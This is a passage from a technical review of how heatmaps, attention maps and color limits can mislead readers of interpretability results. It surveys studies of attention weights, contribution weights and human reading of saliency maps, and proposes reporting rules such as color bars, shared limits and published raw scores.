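Attention maps raise the question of what to plot even more directly. An attention head multiplies each attention weight by a vector computed from the corresponding token, then adds the results. A large weight on a short vector may contribute less than a small weight on a long one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore propose plotting the length of each weighted vector:

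$$\lVert \alpha_j v_j \rVert = \alpha_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight for token $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector the head computes from it. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT adds special tokens to its input, including one that marks the beginning and others that separate passages. Earlier studies had found that these tokens, along with periods and commas, receive a lot of attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights, but the weighted vectors were generally small.

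Attention weight and vector length largely cancel out. Their rank correlation was −0.69 for separator tokens, so the separators with the most attention tended to have the shortest vectors. It was −0.34 for the beginning token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues show this with two grids of heads, one colored by attention to the separators and the other by the length of the separators' vectors. Most heads that are dark in one grid are light in the other.

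This supports an earlier suggestion that a BERT head attends to separators when it has nothing useful to compute. A map of the weights alone would suggest instead that separators are the most important part of the sentence. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT computes shorter vectors for common words, although it doesn't give those words systematically less attention.

They also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model, using the attention between the two languages to work out which German word matched each English one. The weighted vectors agreed with alignments made by people more closely than the weights alone did. This is better evidence than the maps from BERT, because there was a correct answer to compare with.

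### Hiding special tokens

Since special tokens can take most of the attention, some researchers hide them and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, did this for BERT models trained on arithmetic and tic-tac-toe, to make subtle patterns easier to see. The next table compares the options for an invented head that attends to a separator and two words:

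| | Separator | "the" | "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Vector length | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Weight × length | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Weight after hiding the separator | hidden | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The separator has the strongest color in a map of attention weights. "Doctor" has the strongest color in a map of weighted vectors, and "the" has the strongest color in a map that hides the separator and rescales the attention weights. Each map shows its own quantity correctly, but a reader who takes all three to show "what the head looks at" would get three different answers.

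Rescaling also removes the difference between a head that attends mostly to the words and one that attends mostly to the separator. Another head might give no attention to the separator, 0.60 to "the" and 0.40 to "doctor". After the separator is hidden, the two heads look identical, although the first gives the words only a fifth of its attention. Rescaling resembles per-plot limits, but it changes the numbers before the software assigns colors, so shared limits can't reverse it.

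Ballout and colleagues report that in the later layers, particularly layer 10, they could often predict the model's answer from the tokens that received the most attention. Hiding the special tokens could make this pattern look stronger than it is, because a small amount of attention to the answer can become a large share of what remains. But they also trained the model with nearly all of its weights fixed except those in one layer, and training layer 10 worked better than training layer 12, the last one. This result doesn't depend on the heatmap's colors, and it supports the idea that layer 10 is useful for the task, though it doesn't confirm what the attention pattern means.

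For each layer, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* calculates how the attention given to documents is divided among them, then subtracts the shares in one experimental condition from those in another. Red means a document's share grew, and 0.02 on the color bar means an increase of 2 percentage points. The paper explains that using shares removes differences in how much attention each layer gives to documents overall. A layer that gives documents 1 percent of its attention can therefore look the same as one that gives them 50 percent. This suits a paper about how attention moves between documents, but it would mislead someone looking for the layers that attend to documents most.

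Leaving the special tokens in the heatmap can also hide differences between the other tokens. An attention viewer hosted on Hugging Face uses fixed color limits of 0 and 1 for all heads by default. With those limits, the separator in the invented example would be bright, while "the" and "doctor" would be nearly the same dark color. The viewer can also set limits automatically for each panel, but that would hardly help here because the separator would still set the upper limit.

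### Contribution weights

Vector length leaves out direction. If two long vectors point in opposite directions, they can cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take this into account by measuring how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the combined output $o$:

$$c_j = \alpha_j \, \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \, \cos(v_j, o)$$

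The cosine is 1 if the token's vector points the same way as the output, 0 if the two are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contribution weights add up to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative, so they need a diverging palette.

The paper's opening figure compares attention maps with contribution maps for heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The first token receives much of the weight in the attention maps but adds very little to the output in the contribution maps. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. Attention weights alone explained only 5.5 percent of the variation in contribution weights across all tokens, 7.9 percent for the first token, and 44.9 percent for the others. Combining attention with direction explained 83.4 percent for the others. An attention map is therefore a poor guide to the first token's contribution and only a moderate guide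 to the rest.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested which measure best identifies important tokens by removing the tokens each one ranked highest and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm. In all four models they tried, contribution weights performed best on both tests, attention weights performed worst, and accounting for vector length gave results in between. The main comparison leaves out sink tokens because removing them is so damaging. It also ranks tokens by the absolute size of their contributions, so it doesn't test whether readers would benefit from seeing the signs.

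Contribution weights can also have a small denominator. Suppose a head adds two weighted vectors that point in opposite directions, with lengths 1.0 and 0.9. The output has length 0.1, so the contribution weights are 10 and −9. They add up to 1, but in a heatmap with shared limits they would squeeze every other head's weights into a narrow range of colors, even though this head does almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that divides by the combined output of all the heads in the layer, which makes the heads comparable. This version is less likely to produce such extreme weights, because one head's vectors can cancel without making the whole layer's output small.

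A model may still depend on a token whose contribution is small. The sink's vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, so it can cancel the combined effect of many small attention weights. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank this vector to zero in most of Llama's layers, the model's predictions became steadily worse. The first token is nearly blank on their contribution maps, but a researcher who hid it to make an attention map easier to read would be leaving out a token that the model depends on.

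## Experiments with people who read colored explanations

We can calculate that two heatmaps of the same scores look different, but we need an experiment to find out whether people draw different conclusions from them. Many studies of explanations don't test this, because they compare people who see a map with people who don't. For example, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) varied whether participants saw saliency maps and classification scores, but not how the maps were colored. A few studies did change the display, and one of them changed the color limits.

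### Judging whether a map fits an object

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger ran Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs and asked people whether each map faithfully captured an object in the photograph, such as a polar bear. A good map had to cover most of the object, stay mostly within it and include its most characteristic parts. The researchers picked maps that fit the object imperfectly, because they expected how a map was displayed to matter little when it obviously hit or missed the object.

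Of the 90 participants, 30 saw heatmaps, 30 saw contour lines and 30 saw masks, which show only the pixels above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map with different settings and selected every version that they thought captured the object. The settings were the two color limits for heatmaps, the threshold for masks and the lowest level drawn for contours. The scores in every map ran from 0 to 1, so the study tested clipping but not shared limits.

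The type of display had no significant effect on its own. But people accepted more versions as the overlap between the map and the object increased, and this effect was almost twice as large for heatmaps and contours as for masks. An increase of 0.1 in overlap, measured as intersection over union, added about 0.80 accepted versions for heatmaps, 0.85 for contours and 0.44 for masks.

Zhao and colleagues think people used the extra detail to discount weak regions. One participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps of a polar bear and seemed to ignore the dimmer areas around the animal. Another accepted only three of the masks for the same map, apparently because a hard threshold cut the bear in two at the waist. This is some evidence that hard thresholds make people reject maps they would otherwise accept. Heatmaps and contours did not differ significantly, although participants found contours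 somewhat more demanding.

People also accepted more maps that spread beyond the object than maps that covered too little of it. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map overshot the object and 2.41 when it fell short. For maps that overshot, the average was 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks.

If researchers share this tolerance, they could miss a model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier recognizes dogs partly by the grass around them. Its map may cover both the dog and the grass, and a reader satisfied that the dog is covered might not ask why the grass is highlighted. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because participants judged the map's fit, not the model's behavior.

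The count of accepted versions is also an imperfect measure of tolerance because it depends on how many of the nine settings produce a good fit. For example, raising the threshold might shrink an overshooting map to the right size in four versions, while lowering it might expand an undersized map to the right size in only two. A participant with no preference for overshooting could then accept more versions of the overshooting map.

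### The lower limit and the full range

Zhao and colleagues then analyzed which settings people accepted and found that, for heatmaps, the lower color limit had the strongest influence. People preferred a high lower limit for maps that extended beyond the object and a low one for maps that covered too little of it.

For example, a map might have scores of 0.9 on a dog's head, 0.5 on its body and 0.3 on the grass. The palette in the experiment ran from dark for low scores to bright yellow for high ones, so positions with scores near 0 look like background.

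| Color limits | Head (0.9) | Body (0.5) | Grass (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 and 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 0 and 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Raising the lower limit to 0.3 darkens the grass and shrinks the highlighted region to the dog. Lowering the upper limit to 0.7 makes everything brighter but doesn't shrink the region. It makes sense that the lower limit matters more for judging where the highlighted region ends.

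People responded similarly to the full range from 0 to 1 and to some narrower ranges with the same midpoint. In the table, that would mean people accept the first and last rows about equally often, even though the grass is visible in only one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the strong influence of the lower limit, which also differs between those two rows. The analysis sorts all possible pairs of limits into nine groups, which is too coarse to show how far the limits can move before people notice.

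The result, even if it is right, applies only to whether a map covers an object, so it doesn't show that the choice of range is harmless. The last row makes the head look twice as strong as the body, when its score is 1.8 times as high, and gives the grass no visible score. Narrower limits distort how much stronger one region looks than another, and nobody asked the participants to make that comparison.

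People also accepted maps with an almost two-level pattern more readily than maps with many intermediate scores, especially when the map extended beyond the object. Clipping pushes any map toward a two-level pattern, so it might also make maps more acceptable. This is a guess, because the researchers measured the pattern in the underlying scores, not in the clipped pictures.

The team also built a tool that predicts how likely people are to accept a map at each setting. They intended it to help designers anticipate an audience's reaction, but caution that it doesn't identify a correct setting. A researcher could also use such a tool, or trial and error, to find the limits that make a mediocre map look convincing.

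Ordinary readers may be less consistent than these participants, because a published figure usually shows only one version of a picture. In early trials, the researchers showed one picture at a time, and the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the pictures. They then switched to showing nine versions side by side to give people some context.

### Rating randomly colored words

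The best evidence for text comes from Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. Every word had a background between almost white and fully saturated red, and participants believed that the color showed the word's importance to a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. Participants rated the importance of one word per sentence to the model from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

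The colors were random and different for each participant, so a word's length had no connection with its score. Any influence of length on the ratings must therefore have come from the readers, and it can be detected without knowing what rating a given shade of red should receive.

Color saturation had by far the strongest effect, so people did largely follow the display. But several other factors also had significant effects:

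- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the initial rise comes from the larger colored area behind a longer word.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings than words in short ones.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if people were partly answering which words they would have used themselves.
- Ratings drifted upward during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence.
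- A word got a higher rating if its color was strong compared with the other words in its sentence.

The last effect matters for color limits. Suppose a word scores 0.5 in two sentences, but the surrounding words score 0.1 in one sentence and 0.9 in the other. The software gives the word the same red both times, but people tend to rate it as more important when the surrounding words score 0.1. In effect, readers do some per-plot normalization of their own. Shared limits ensure that the same color represents the same score in every plot, but people may still read that color differently from one plot to the next.

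Comments from participants support this interpretation. One explained a rating of 3 by writing "I see 4 different levels of highlights" and placing the word third among them. Others seemed to treat a very pale word as having no color, although its score was low but not zero. If readers of a patching heatmap do the same, they will read weak effects as zeros even without a hard threshold.

Another participant gave a period a rating of 3, despite its red color, because they didn't see why a period would matter. This is a sensible view of language, but it misreads the display. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT assigns high attention weights to periods and commas, so a reader who discounts strong colors on punctuation would misread many of its attention maps.

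Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. The effects of word length and sentence length reappeared, as did the upward drift. The effect of a word's color relative to the rest of its sentence did not, but capital letters, grammatical role and position in the sentence had effects that were not found in the English study. Another English study, with 60 people, used scores from integrated gradients instead of random numbers. The effects of word length and relative color returned, but the drift and the effect of sentence length did not.

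Word length is the most reliable distortion, since it appeared in all three studies. The evidence that people judge colors relative to the rest of the sentence is weaker, since two studies support it and one goes against it.

### Bar charts and corrected colors

The study with 60 people also tested two possible remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colors, 50 with a bar above each word instead of a colored background, and 50 with corrected colors. All the bars had the same width, so long words no longer got more ink than short ones.

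To correct the distortion, Schuff and colleagues used their statistical model of the ratings from the first English study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. They then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words redder, in small steps, until the predicted distortion was as small as possible. The model predicted that this would remove between 84 and 100 percent of the distortion in three sample sentences.

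Real readers responded less neatly:

| Distortion | Bars | Corrected colors |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Removed | Replaced by a different distortion |
| Drift during the session | No significant change | Removed |
| Comparison with other words in the sentence | Not repaired | Not repaired |

The result for bars and word length is convincing because the estimated effect of length was almost exactly zero. The result for the drift is weaker because the drift wasn't significant with ordinary colors in this study. The correction may have had little to remove.

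Schuff and colleagues expected bars to stop people from comparing words within a sentence, because the top and bottom of the drawing area give fixed reference points for 1 and 0, but people still compared them. This may be a habit that people apply to any display with several values, in which case changing the palette or replacing it with bars won't eliminate it.

Color correction also has a drawback that bars don't, because it gives two words with the same score different colors if one is longer or more emotional. Readers then can't use a color bar to convert the colors back into scores, so the method is unsuitable for a figure that they want to check.

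### The influence of neighboring words

If readers compare a word with the rest of its sentence, the words right next to it might matter most. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 Wikipedia sentences and the same rating question. They analyzed ratings from 64 people who saw random colors and 36 who saw colors based on SHAP values.

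When the colors were random, unrelated neighboring words tended to produce a contrast effect. A word seemed less important beside a more strongly colored word and more important beside a paler one. This resembles simultaneous contrast between gray squares, but the meaning of the words also mattered. The effect could reverse when the word on the left belonged to the same phrase. In "New York", for example, a strongly colored "New" made a moderately colored "York" seem more important.

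A purely visual effect wouldn't depend on whether two words form a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people examine unrelated words separately but process a phrase as a unit, so some of one word's importance spreads to the next.

The details are less certain than the general finding. The effect of an unrelated left neighbor was fairly clear (p = 0.002), but two other effects only just met the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). With SHAP values, the phrase effects came from the right neighbor instead of the left. In actual explanations, neighboring words often have related scores, which makes it harder to separate a neighbor's influence from that of the word itself. The study did confirm the earlier effects of word length and drift with both kinds of colors.

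The paper also contains an accidental example of per-plot normalization. Its main figure has four panels that use color to show the estimated influence of neighbors, and each panel has its own color range. One panel seems to show a contrast effect from right neighbors within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues warn in a footnote that the normalization "inflates the minimal differences" in this panel and that the effect isn't significant (p = 0.578). Someone who skipped the footnote could easily mistake the effect for a finding.

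For interpretability figures, the contrast effect probably matters more than the phrase effect, because every attention head in a grid has neighbors but the heads don't form phrases. Researchers may expect neighboring layers to work together, much as readers expect "New" and "York" to belong together, though nobody has tested whether this expectation changes how researchers read the colors.

### Confidence in wrong answers

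Misreading a figure is less harmful if readers are unsure of their interpretation. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measured readers' accuracy and confidence. The paper introduces concept activation vectors, which measure how much a human concept, such as stripes, influences a classifier. To compare this method with saliency maps, the researchers needed networks for which they knew the right answer.

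The researchers trained networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word printed at the bottom. In some training sets the word always matched the picture, and in others it was often wrong, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they tested each network on photographs without captions. If it still recognized cabs, it was relying on the picture.

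Fifty crowdworkers then looked at saliency maps from these networks. Each person completed six tasks, one for every combination of three classes and two attribution methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each task showed four photographs with their maps. The worker rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, each on a 10-point scale, and then their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

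People who saw the maps chose the right answer 52 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. If the 300 answers were independent, the sampling error would be about 3 percentage points, so the result is consistent with guessing. People marked similar shares of their right and wrong answers as "very confident." Whenever one of the two attribution methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

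The students who used the rainbow palette in the artery experiment also did worse but didn't rate themselves lower. Two experiments with such different tasks are not much evidence, but both suggest that readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a colored picture has misled them.

The cause of the wrong answers about captions is less clear. Kim and colleagues didn't vary the colors or limits, so the errors could have come from the attribution methods, the display or the readers. Captions have sharp, high-contrast strokes, which saliency maps may highlight whether or not the network depends on them.

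The question also required participants to compare total scores across regions of different sizes, which is difficult to do by eye. Suppose the caption covers 1,000 pixels with an average score of 0.50, and the rest of the photograph covers 40,000 pixels with an average of 0.05. The caption looks ten times as strong, but its scores total 500, while those in the rest of the photograph total 2,000. A reader who goes by the brightest region would pick the caption, even though the rest of the photograph contributes four times as much. Printing the two totals beside the map would answer the question, provided the attribution method is sound.

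The experiment supports a warning about saliency maps more than it supports the researchers' alternative. They compared their own method's scores with the known answers, but they didn't show those scores to the crowdworkers and ask the same questions, so the paper doesn't measure how well people read them.

### Jet compared with blur

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested whether the jet palette is worse than a display that adds no color. Participants looked at a photograph and predicted which of two categories a classifier would choose. Some saw a jet saliency map laid over the photograph at 40 percent opacity. Others saw a copy of the photograph with the important regions sharp and the unimportant ones blurred. The rest saw no map.

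The researchers found no significant difference between jet maps and blurred ones, though they had reasons to expect blur to work better. In a jet map, the colors mix with those of the photograph, and unimportant regions remain visible and can attract attention. The analysis covered 631 people, of whom 209 saw jet maps and 203 saw blurred ones. Each person made 150 predictions.

The paper's supplement gives separate regression results for jet and blur, which are easier to read when converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.5 times as high as without a map.

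| | Classifier was wrong | Classifier was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jet map | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Blurred map | 1.54 | 0.61 |

With either display, people got better at predicting the classifier's mistakes and worse at predicting its correct answers. Without a map, they mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would. A map made them more willing to expect an error.

Whether maps and example photographs help people predict a classifier's answers depends on how often the classifier is wrong. People who saw maps together with helpful examples correctly predicted 44.0 percent of the errors and 78.9 percent of the correct answers, compared with 32.5 and 85.3 percent for people who saw neither. Their overall accuracy was higher, at about 55 percent instead of 50, because the experiment contained twice as many wrong classifications as right ones. If the classifier had been right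 90 percent of the time, the same rates would have lowered their accuracy from about 80 to 75 percent.

The similar results for jet and blur are good evidence that the palette makes little difference when people only need to find the highlighted part of a photograph. Jet works for this task because its strongest color is easy to find. But the maps in this study were smooth, and the color limits didn't vary. Participants also didn't have to compare two scores, follow a gradual change or spot a weak region, so the results don't rule out the problems with jet described earlier.

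### Overlays and contours with an AI reader

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that seems at first to contradict the finding that people read heatmaps and contours about equally well. It tests explanations of features extracted from image models. Each explanation shows photographs that strongly activate a feature, with the active regions marked by either a translucent color overlay or colored contours. A judge then sees two new photographs and tries to pick the one that activates the feature more.

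The judge was GPT-5.6-Terra, an AI model from OpenAI, so its results aren't evidence about how people read colors. It was right 70.6 percent of the time with overlays and 67.0 percent with contours. When it also saw versions of the photographs reconstructed with the feature weakened and strengthened, it was right 72.1 percent of the time with overlays and 70.5 percent with contours.

The 3.6-point difference between overlays and contours is uncertain even for an AI judge. The test used 200 features and 1,000 pairs of bird photographs, so each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. In the paper's other tests of overlays with the same bird collection and image model, the judge scored 66.3 percent with 1,000 features and 63.4 percent with 200. The choice of features can apparently shift the result by more than 3.6 points.

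Gu and colleagues suggest that overlays separate strong from weak regions more clearly, particularly when much of the image is active. That is plausible for people too, but people and AI models may make different mistakes. The model received instructions that redder means higher in the overlays, whereas human readers often have to infer this from the picture. An AI model also doesn't have a human eye, so there is no reason to expect it to share people's contrast effects or difficulty with fine color detail.

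Results like these help researchers choose a display when an AI model will describe features from heatmaps, which is increasingly common. They can't replace an experiment with people when the figure is for people.

### From laypeople to researchers

Most participants in these studies were crowdworkers or students, and none of the studies set out to recruit interpretability researchers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning researchers might read saliency maps differently because they know more about how models behave. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as only a "proof of existence" that context can influence laypeople in one realistic setting.

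How well these results apply to researchers probably depends on the cause of each error. Contrast between neighboring colors and the amount of colored area seem likely to affect them too, because training in machine learning doesn't change how the eye works. The students in the artery experiment missed many diseased regions despite their medical training.

Other errors should shrink with experience. A researcher is less likely than a participant to think that a pale cell has a score of exactly zero. In the German study, the upward drift in ratings leveled off after about half of the sentences, so it may be irrelevant to someone who has already read thousands of heatmaps. Researchers can also print the scores, change the limits and redraw the figure, which the participants could not do. That only helps if they suspect a problem, and the evidence on confidence suggests that people often don't.

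Expectations could, in some cases, make researchers worse than laypeople at reading colored explanations. Crowdworkers gave higher ratings to words they themselves considered important. A researcher usually has a much more specific hypothesis, perhaps that a certain head copies names, and may be quick to accept a bright cell in the expected place. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) similarly describes data scientists who have worked on a model for a long time and are inclined to accept explanations that match their beliefs.

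The same review describes a survey in which many data scientists trusted explanation tools too much, especially popular ones, and warns that users tend to take visual explanations such as SHAP plots at face value. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) also cites research in which data scientists misused SHAP and relied on it too much. Both papers summarize other people's work, possibly the same study. These findings give reason to doubt that technical training protects people from overconfident readings, but they don't show that color limits caused the misplaced trust.

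The tasks also make these results harder to apply to researchers. Participants judged one photograph, one sentence or one small set of maps at a time, while researchers often compare separate panels to decide whether a head matters more on one prompt than on another. None of these experiments tested that comparison with separately scaled plots, although, judging by the arithmetic, it is probably where per-plot normalization misleads readers most.

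A limited search found no study that tested researchers on color limits. Such a study would be fairly simple to run, because the correct answers can be read from the scores. One question could use the four invented heads. Half of the researchers would see prompts A and B with separate limits, and half with shared limits. Everyone would say on which prompt Head 2 has the larger effect and how sure they are. The correct answer is prompt A, but with separate limits the colors suggest prompt B. Adding color bars for some participants would also show whether researchers use them when the colors suggest the wrong answer.

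## Reporting rules that would prevent overconfident readings

Most display errors are easy to prevent, because the researcher already has the scores and color limits when drawing the figure. Arithmetic shows which false readings each of the following rules would prevent. Few experiments have tested whether a color bar or shared limits help readers draw better conclusions, so the case for most of the rules rests on the arithmetic.

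### Print the color bar and its limits

A numbered color bar helps prevent the most basic mistake, taking the strongest color for a strong effect. Its label should name the quantity and unit, and its numbers should refer to the scores before any rescaling. For Grad-CAM maps already rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the author can print the original maximum under each image, with "maximum 2" under the photograph of the dog and "maximum 0.002" under the empty kitchen.

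Adding a color bar takes a few millimeters of space and a line or two of code. Readers may still ignore the bar or read it slowly. Everyone in Kim and colleagues' grid experiments had a legend, yet people took longer when it assigned lighter colors to larger values. A bar therefore works best with a palette that runs in the direction readers expect.

For a small grid, researchers can also print the score in each cell. A grid of 12 layers by 12 heads has room for two digits per cell, but one of 32 layers by 32 heads usually doesn't.

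### Share limits, then magnify

Panels that readers will compare should have the same color limits if their scores have the same unit. This keeps readers from wrongly concluding that Head 2 matters more on prompt B than on prompt A.

The main objection to shared limits is that they hide small but real effects. With limits of −0.80 and 0.80, Head 1's effect of 0.04 on prompt B maps to 0.53 on the palette, which is almost white. If its standard error were 0.006, the effect would be more than six standard errors from zero, but a reader who saw the nearly white cell could wrongly conclude that Head 1 does nothing on prompt B.

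Paired panels address this objection. The researcher plots the effects on prompt B twice, once with the shared limits and once with limits of −0.04 and 0.04, and labels the second panel "colors magnified 20 times". The first panel shows that the effects are small, and the second shows that Head 1 has the largest. The magnified panel needs its own color bar and should be set apart from the others so that readers don't compare colors between them.

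Pairing every panel doubles the size of the figure. For 30 prompts, it would be enough to show all of them with shared color limits and magnify the few that the text discusses.

### Keep zero neutral and report clipping

Setting the neutral color at zero prevents readers from mistaking the direction of an effect. This rule needs no experimental support, because a figure that shows a helpful head in the color for harmful ones is wrong however people read it. The drawback is that some colors go unused when most scores are positive. If the plot shows patched logit differences instead of changes, the neutral color should mark the corrupted run's value.

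A figure with clipped scores should report how many were clipped and the most extreme score. In the invented map of 100 pixels, an upper limit at the 95th percentile clips five pixels, the largest of which scores 20. A map whose scores rose evenly from 0.01 to 1.00 would also have five clipped pixels, so the count alone can't distinguish harmless clipping from clipping that hides most of the evidence. The caption can give both numbers in one sentence, such as "Five of 100 pixels exceed the upper limit of 0.95, and the largest is 20." Pointed ends on the color bar make the clipping visible to readers who skip the caption.

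### Publish the raw scores

Papers should include a file of the raw scores behind each figure so that anyone can redraw it with different color limits. This is the only rule that lets readers correct display choices the author didn't think to mention. The file should contain signed scores from before normalization, with a separate score for each prompt, because averages aren't enough to recompute the effects in another metric.

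Storage is rarely a problem for patching results. A file covering 144 heads and 500 prompts has 72,000 numbers. Pixel-level maps take more space, at about 50,000 numbers per photograph, so a paper with thousands of maps might publish only the ones in its figures, along with code to generate the rest.

Few readers will download the file, and Taylor and colleagues make the same point about brain images. The file mainly helps reviewers and researchers who already doubt a figure, so it can't replace a good display.

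### Add a display that doesn't depend on color

A ranked bar chart with intervals works well alongside a heatmap of attention heads. Readers can compare bar lengths from a common baseline and use the intervals to see which differences might be noise. They may still judge each bar against the others, as Schuff and colleagues' readers did. A bar chart also loses the arrangement of heads by layer, which is often the reason for drawing a heatmap.

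In a ranked bar chart, the top bar tends to be an overestimate. Suppose none of 144 heads has any effect, and each head's average measured effect has a standard error of 0.02. The largest of the 144 averages will typically be about 0.05 by chance. Researchers can avoid this error by using one set of prompts to choose the top heads and another to measure their effects.

Heatmaps have no obvious place for an uncertainty interval. In *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty in maps that color each region by a statistic. They borrowed the design of color-blindness tests, in which people look for a number made of colored dots, and used uncertainty to hide the number. A good display should make a pattern visible if and only if a statistical test would support it.

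Maps based on resampling stopped people from seeing spurious patterns, but maps that showed the estimate by hue and its uncertainty by saturation did not. In one resampling method, software divides each region into small squares and colors each square by a value drawn at random from the plausible range. A head with an effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.05 would appear as a mixture of pale reds and blues, and few readers would take it for a positive effect.

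This suggests that fading uncertain cells may not be enough, since fading also mutes a color without changing its hue. But Mason and colleagues tested geographic maps, and the cells in a large grid of heads may be too small to divide.

### Thresholds and heavy tails

Researchers can also use a numerical rule instead of judging figures by eye. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* counts a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. Zhang and Nanda adopted this rule to avoid relying on visual inspection. With it, two researchers who have the same scores get the same list of heads, whatever palette they use.

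The rule worked fairly well on GPT-2 small, where every head it detected belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers found, but it missed much of that circuit. Zhang and Nanda conclude that a full account still requires extensive manual inspection and a more precise form of patching.

The rule is unreliable when the scores have heavy tails, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest, because those few inflate the standard deviation. Suppose that among 144 heads, one has an effect of 0.80, five have effects of 0.10, and the others have none:

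| | All 144 heads | Without the strongest head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Standard deviation | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| Upper threshold | 0.146 | 0.040 |
| Heads at 0.10 detected | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The five weaker heads have the same effects in both columns, but the strongest head hides them. An outlier causes the same problem with min-max limits, except that a list of detected heads looks more objective than a pale heatmap.

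The rule makes the opposite error when the scores are only noise. About 4.6 percent of normally distributed scores are more than two standard deviations from their mean, so the rule would flag six or seven of 144 heads even if none of them did anything. It can never flag more than a quarter of the heads, because at most a quarter of any set of numbers can be that far from the mean. It can't flag any of the four invented heads, because none of four scores can be more than 1.73 standard deviations from their mean.

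An interval for each head, computed from the spread of its scores across prompts, is a better basis for deciding whether an effect is real, because the strongest head doesn't widen the other heads' intervals. But even if none of the 144 heads had an effect, about seven would have a 95 percent interval that excludes zero. A simple correction is to require a score to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of two. The researcher should separately decide how large an effect must be to matter, and state that cutoff in the units of the score.

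### Tables with several metrics

A table of results for each metric shows which findings depend on the choice of metric. Zhang and Nanda list the heads they detected in GPT-2 small with probability, logit difference and KL divergence. KL divergence measures how much the patched run's predictions for all possible next words differ from the clean run's. When they corrupted prompts by replacing a name, all three metrics detected three of the four heads that steer the name-copying heads. Only logit difference and KL divergence detected both of the heads that make the correct name less likely.

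Such a table shows that the first result doesn't depend on the metric but the second does. This would be harder to see in three side-by-side heatmaps, because the metrics have different units and can't share color limits. The table takes little extra compute, since the same model runs provide all three metrics. Any flaws in the detection rule will still affect the counts, so the table should also give effect sizes.

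### A control panel from a randomized model

The simplest control for a saliency map is a second panel showing the map for the same image from a network with random weights. This helps keep readers from taking an outline as evidence of what the trained network learned when an untrained network would produce the same outline.

The panels for the trained and randomized networks need identical color limits, because separate scaling would hide any difference in strength. Random weights also vary, and their scale affects the size of the scores, so the researcher should test several randomized networks and report how they were initialized. This usually takes only a few extra model runs and no training.

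Patching heatmaps require an extra precaution, which is to divide the effects in both the trained and randomized models by the trained model's gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A randomized language model barely distinguishes the two prompts, so its own gap is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates small effects. Suppose the gap is 8 logits in the trained model and 0.02 in the randomized one. If a patch changes the randomized model's logit difference by 0.01, dividing by that model's own gap gives a normalized effect of 0.5, which would look like an important component. Dividing by the trained model's gap gives about 0.001, and the control panel is correctly almost blank.

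### The lineup test

With a single control, the researcher must still judge whether two pictures differ. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed a stricter test that works like a police lineup. The researcher simulates 19 datasets without the supposed pattern, plots them the same way as the real data, and places the real plot at random among them. A viewer who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different.

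If the real data have no more structure than the simulated data, each of the 20 plots is equally likely to be the one picked, so the false-positive rate is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. With six plots it would be 17 percent.

More viewers can lower the rate. If $K$ people look independently, the probability that at least $k$ of them pick the real plot by chance is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\, 0.95^{\,K-j}$$

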